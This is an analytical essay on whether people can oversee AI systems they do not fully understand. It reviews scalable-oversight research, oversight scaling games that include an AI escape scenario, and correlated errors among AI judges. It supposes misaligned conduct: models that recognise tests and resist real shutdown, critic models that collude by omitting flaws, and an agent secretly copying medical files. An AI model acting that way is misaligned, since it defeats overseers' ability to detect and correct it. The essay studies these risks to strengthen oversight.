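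Engineers have long managed automated machinery in this way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines and gave the supervisor five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the machine, intervening, and learning from the result. As machines do more on their own, monitoring becomes harder, and supervisors do more of their useful work before the machine starts and after it finishes.

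One ability can compensate for another only up to a point. People may be unable to switch off a system they depend on, and Critch and Krueger warn that a sufficiently capable system might also act to stop them. Planning also requires some understanding, since people can't rule out a harm they haven't thought of. If overseers can't follow a system's reasoning, can't specify what they want and can't safely stop it, they have no remaining way to control it.

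Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a formula, *G*(*t*) = *C*~AI~(*t*) − *C*~control~(*t*), where *C*~AI~ is what AI systems can do at time *t*, *C*~control~ is people's combined capacity to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them, and *G* is the gap between the two. The formula can't be used to measure the gap, because neither quantity has agreed units. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since a safe margin may remain, and that a constant gap doesn't prove it is adequate. Understanding is only one part of *C*~control~, so people could in principle make up for understanding less by getting better at another part, such as monitoring or interrupting.

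Liu and Xu, who require people to understand how a system makes decisions, would allow AI full autonomy in low-risk routine work. For high-risk operations such as surgery, they would use it only to support a human who makes the final decision. This is sensible if the human can judge the AI's advice. If the AI is much better than she is and she can't follow its reasoning, she may make the final decision only in name, unless someone or something else can help her assess its recommendations.

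### What governments and companies promise

Some of the people who build these systems acknowledge that they do not fully understand them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discusses "Intellect we don't fully understand" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He recalls that early results in 2023 convinced him he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime, and he calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

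On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

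Burnham, like the governments that negotiated in Geneva, endorsed control without settling what the humans would have to understand. Independent checks and disclosure could at least help people discover a system's effects and limits. Britain had already committed in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute will help develop these practices but doesn't seek to impose requirements on companies.

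In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing its task. The draft requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal, an American education technology magazine, reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

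A model that reliably followed this code would be much easier to control, whether or not anyone could follow its reasoning. A user who misunderstood what it was doing could still notice a bad result and stop it. But Microsoft would have to establish that the model accepts being shut down. If Microsoft relied only on tests, a model that recognised them might pass them all and still resist a real shutdown.

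## Can AI assistants supply the understanding that overseers lack?

AI assistants can supply some of this understanding, mainly by pointing out things that an overseer can check for herself. When she can't check them, she has to decide whether to trust the assistants, which is hard because different AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

### How the proposal works

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

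Suppose a benefits office asks an AI model to write a 5,000-line program that calculates payments. The official responsible for the program can't read code. A typical arrangement has four steps:

1. One model writes the program.
2. Other models examine it. One divides it into parts and summarises what each part does, while another looks for mistakes.
3. The official reads their report and checks what she can.
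4. She approves the program, rejects it or asks for changes. Developers may also use her decision to train the models.

The critic might report that the program treats anyone with no recorded income as if they earned the maximum. The official can check this in a minute by entering an invented claimant with no recorded income, though she might never have thought of the test herself.

The method relies on the assumption that judging the assistants' work is easier than judging the original work, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) clearly states. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is usually easier than finding it.

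The proposal has several versions. In debate, AI models argue for and against an answer, and a person judges their arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people train AI on simple evaluation tasks that they can judge, then use that AI to help them judge harder ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers it too early to rank such methods for AI agents in real use.

### When the overseer can't judge the report

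One objection is that the person's own understanding still limits oversight, however good the assistants are. Suppose the critic also reports that two parts of the program could change the same record at once and erase a payment, but the model that wrote the program denies this. The official can't tell which is right. The critic could give her a clearer explanation or design a test, but if she can't understand either, she has to take someone's word for it.

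The overseer has a worse problem if the critic reports nothing, because she can't tell whether the program is sound or the critic missed a flaw. She could ask another model to check the critic, but then she has to decide whether to trust that model.

Assistants can still help the official catch mistakes that she would have missed alone. But the objection does mean that the arrangement is only as good as her ability to check what they report, or to tell when she can rely on them without checking.

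### Critics that find flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. People found something wrong with 54 per cent of the model's own summaries without help, and with 78 per cent when they were shown eight of its criticisms.

To check whether people were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had human writers hide a flaw in some summaries and record it. People found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with the model's help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases. The model therefore seems to have helped people find real flaws, though they still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

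The models may also have recognised flaws that they didn't describe. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this skill was catching up with the models' ability to tell a flawed answer from a good one. If an assistant rates a program as bad but can't describe the flaw, the official has no specific criticism to check.

Two years later, OpenAI built a critic for computer code, based on GPT-4. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared it with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes by a model, people preferred the critic's comments to the reviewers' 63 per cent of the time.

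The researchers also ran the critic on answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem was serious. When a second person rated flawless answers again without the critic, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time. Some reviewers who saw the critic's output may have been persuaded by a plausible but wrong criticism, but the critic probably directed them to real mistakes.

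The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human still helped. But most of the code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines.

Newer models are far more capable, but they still miss flaws in work that is harder to verify. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of proposals for AI research that differed by one planted flaw. The models often failed to prefer the sound proposal, and the order in which the proposals appeared affected their choice. They tended to favour specific details and conventional methods even when these contained the flaw.

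### Help that makes people worse at correcting AI

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Groups of three people who voted on the answer were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent.

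The people lost much of this advantage when they had help. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, they were right 36.7 per cent of the time unaided, but only 20.6 per cent when Sonnet offered them three possible answers with reasons. The researchers also had Google's Gemini divide each question into smaller ones. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. This may be partly because Gemini usually answered the smaller questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

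On questions the models got right, people did better with help, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes. People recognised 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans without help, and 81.2 or 84.9 per cent with help, depending on the method.

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison of conditions doesn't establish that the help caused the difference. The help also came from the same model whose mistakes people needed to correct, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an independent critic could do. It does show why an office shouldn't let one model both write a program and explain it to the official.

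### Answers that are easier to check

Developers could also train the model that does the work to produce answers people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that ordinary training can make answers harder to check. They rewarded a model only for getting the right answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions became more accurate but eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

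The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, over several rounds. In each round, the verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model then practised two roles, earning rewards for convincing the verifier with right solutions in the "helpful" role and with wrong ones in the "sneaky" role.

Over the rounds of training, people got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, although it used only the small verifier's judgements. The final model was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall in accuracy a "legibility tax".

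The method worked when the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but not with a ten-thousandth. The researchers can't rule out that the smaller verifier would have worked with other settings, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the solutions. If so, the objection about the overseer's understanding applies to AI overseers as well as to people.

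A solution that is easy to check may not describe how the model found it, so it is less helpful for predicting what the model will do next.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by making it accept wrong answers less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

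Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism helped about as much as a longer exchange. The method would then need fewer resources, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Other researchers have run experiments in which people judge debates between AI models.

### How large a gap can oversight cross?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how oversight changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent:

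- In Mafia, a group of players tries to identify the one who is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a deliberately hidden fault in a program.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

They measured general ability with Elo ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. If one model is rated 400 points above another, people should prefer its answers about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

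| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is the least impressive, because a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. These estimates already assume the best number of steps in a process where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

The numbers are not forecasts for real systems, because the models were only pretending to escape, in roles the researchers had given them. The more useful finding is that the effect of greater ability depends on the task. In Debate, models with more general ability were better judges but hardly more successful at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, mainly the opponents improved, because they more often produced a fault that worked, not because they hid it better.

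### Does borrowed understanding count?

People routinely rely on what others know. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is often rational. His examples include his beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, neither of which he had his own evidence for. As Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of his beliefs, but he had too little time and ability to do it for most of them.

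Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom would not have known how the others had arrived at a particular number. If understanding had to be first-hand, nobody would have understood that paper.

His argument requires the layperson to have good reason to think the expert is reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how she could have one when two experts disagree and she can't assess their evidence. He considers five things she can look at:

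- the arguments the experts give, including how well each one answers the other;
- whether other experts agree;
- what people who assess experts think of them, as shown by qualifications, for example;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thinks track records are especially useful because a layperson can sometimes check them. She can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. He is more cautious about treating agreement as evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

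Institutions have built procedures around these tests. A judge with no medical training may have to decide which of two surgeons, testifying for opposing sides, is right about an operation. Each side's lawyers have an incentive to expose mistakes by the other side's surgeon. The judge can ask about the surgeons' experience, and a surgeon who lies in court risks prosecution and losing their career. A minister who relies on scientific advisers can consult scientists outside the government, and journalists and opposition parties may discover bad advice that she missed. A company's board relies on auditors from another firm, whom investors can sue if the accounts are wrong.

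These protections work badly when the adviser isn't really independent. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about \$25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about \$27 million for other work for Enron. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. Enron went bankrupt in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

AI assistants may lack independent interests, a relevant track record and anything to lose. If one company trained both the model that wrote the benefits program and the model that criticises it, nobody involved has an opposing lawyer's motive to look for flaws. An assistant's track record may belong partly to an earlier version, and its test results are weaker evidence if it can recognise when it is being tested. Nobody can deter an assistant by threatening its career. A court can fine the developer, which gives it a reason to build better assistants,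 but this works less directly than a surgeon's fear of prosecution.

Assistants also have an advantage over human experts, because people can test them much more thoroughly. An office can give a critic thousands of programs with planted mistakes, or put the same question to several copies that don't know what the others answered, but a court can't test a surgeon in these ways. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. The official does both when she tests an invented claimant and asks how many planted mistakes the critic usually finds.

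A minister can be in control of a policy she doesn't understand in detail if she knows its likely effects and has good grounds for trusting her advisers. There is no obvious reason why the official couldn't be in the same position with AI assistants. But she can't rely on the assistants alone to learn their limits. Someone else has to test them, and the tracing condition requires at least one human to be in a position to understand what the whole arrangement can do.

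### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Goldman's guru also illustrates the main danger of relying on several AI checkers. The following figures are invented.

If three checkers each catch 80 per cent of flaws and miss flaws independently of one another, all three will miss 0.8 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that 10 per cent of flaws are invisible to all three checkers, but each still catches 80 per cent overall. Out of 1,000 flaws, 100 are invisible, and each checker catches 800 of the other 900, missing one in nine. If these misses are independent, all three checkers miss about one of the 900. With the 100 invisible flaws, that makes about 101 missed out of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

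| Flaws missed out of 1,000 | Independent checkers | Checkers with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 200 | 200 |
| Two checkers | 40 | about 111 |
| Three checkers | 8 | about 101 |
| Ten checkers | almost none | 100 |

Someone who tested the checkers one at a time would see no difference between the two cases. Planting flaws would reveal the difference only if the blind spot hid some of them. If it hid none, the three checkers with the blind spot would catch more than 99.8 per cent of the planted flaws and look better than the independent ones.

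Suppose also that one program in ten has a flaw and that the checkers never raise a false alarm. If three independent checkers approve a program, the chance that it is flawed is about 1 in 1,100. If they share the blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 90. The official might reasonably accept the lower risk for her payments program but not the higher one, yet she sees the same three approvals in both cases.

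Real models do share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

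Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes, *n*~eff~ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation, 0.21, in another group of ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. But the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models tested, including models from different companies.

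### Can the checkers be made more independent?

Optimists about AI assistants reply that an office can choose more varied checkers, by using models from several companies or combining models with other methods. Running the benefits program on thousands of invented claimants may reveal a wrong payment even if every critic missed the faulty line of code. Where someone can state exactly what a program should do, a computer-checked proof would be better still.

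Using models from different companies may not help enough, because companies train their models on similar data and in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing models' answers for contradictions won't always expose these mistakes, because models that consistently make the same error don't produce contradictions.

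People may therefore be useful checkers even when they are no more accurate than another AI. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. To keep this advantage, people probably need to form their own view before they see the AI's. When the person and the AI disagree, it is still hard to know which to believe. The automatic methods the researchers tried for choosing between human and AI answers did no better, on average, than always using whichever source was more accurate overall.

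Optimists also argue that checking work is easier than doing it, so a person can supervise a lot of work by checking a few well-chosen claims. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues that AI help is needed anyway because oversight that relies mainly on people doesn't scale.

This is persuasive when the critic reports a particular mistake, but less so when an assistant summarises a lot of work. The official can check whether each sentence of a summary is true, but she has to look at the work itself to find out what the summary omits. Suppose an AI agent leaves a 500-page record of a week's work, and one page shows that it copied claimants' medical files to another computer. If the summary omits this and she reads 20 pages at random, she has a 4 per cent chance of seeing it. She could ask a second assistant to look for omissions, but if it selects what is important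 in the same way as the first, it may miss the same page.

### Moving up one generation at a time

The optimists' strongest argument is that people could work up to supervising a vastly superior system in stages, using today's models to check slightly stronger ones, then using those to check the next generation. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that much of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. It also treats oversight as partly a question of how much human effort is available for each action, since more effort lets people detect subtler problems.

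A large gap is easier to cross in small steps only if each step is reliable, because every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 59 per cent. Engels and colleagues calculate that adding steps can help a great deal when the task favours the overseer, but that a single step is best when a system of equal ability would usually defeat the overseer. Their calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a model with a flaw that inspection missed might overlook the same flaw in its successor.

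Assistants might also collude with the model they are supposed to check. Engels and colleagues mention that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they did not test this. A critic could collude with the model that wrote a program without exchanging messages with it. If both had picked up the same unwanted goal in training, the critic could leave out any flaw that served that goal while reporting every bug that people had planted. An office could reduce this risk by using an older, weaker critic that it has more reason to trust, but that critic will also miss more flaws.

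The need for oversight may grow as AI gives overseers more help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it receives. It argues that automating the research could narrow this gap by helping people understand and monitor the work, or widen it by producing more work for them to oversee.

People may also become worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes this argument, citing scores of about 65 per cent for human experts and about 94 for the leading model on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Those scores show that AI has improved, not that people have lost skill, but an official who only reads assistants' reports could plausibly forget how to assess a claim without them. The office could have her assess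 some claims herself before she sees the program's answer. This would keep her in practice and might reveal a mistake that all the AI checkers had missed.
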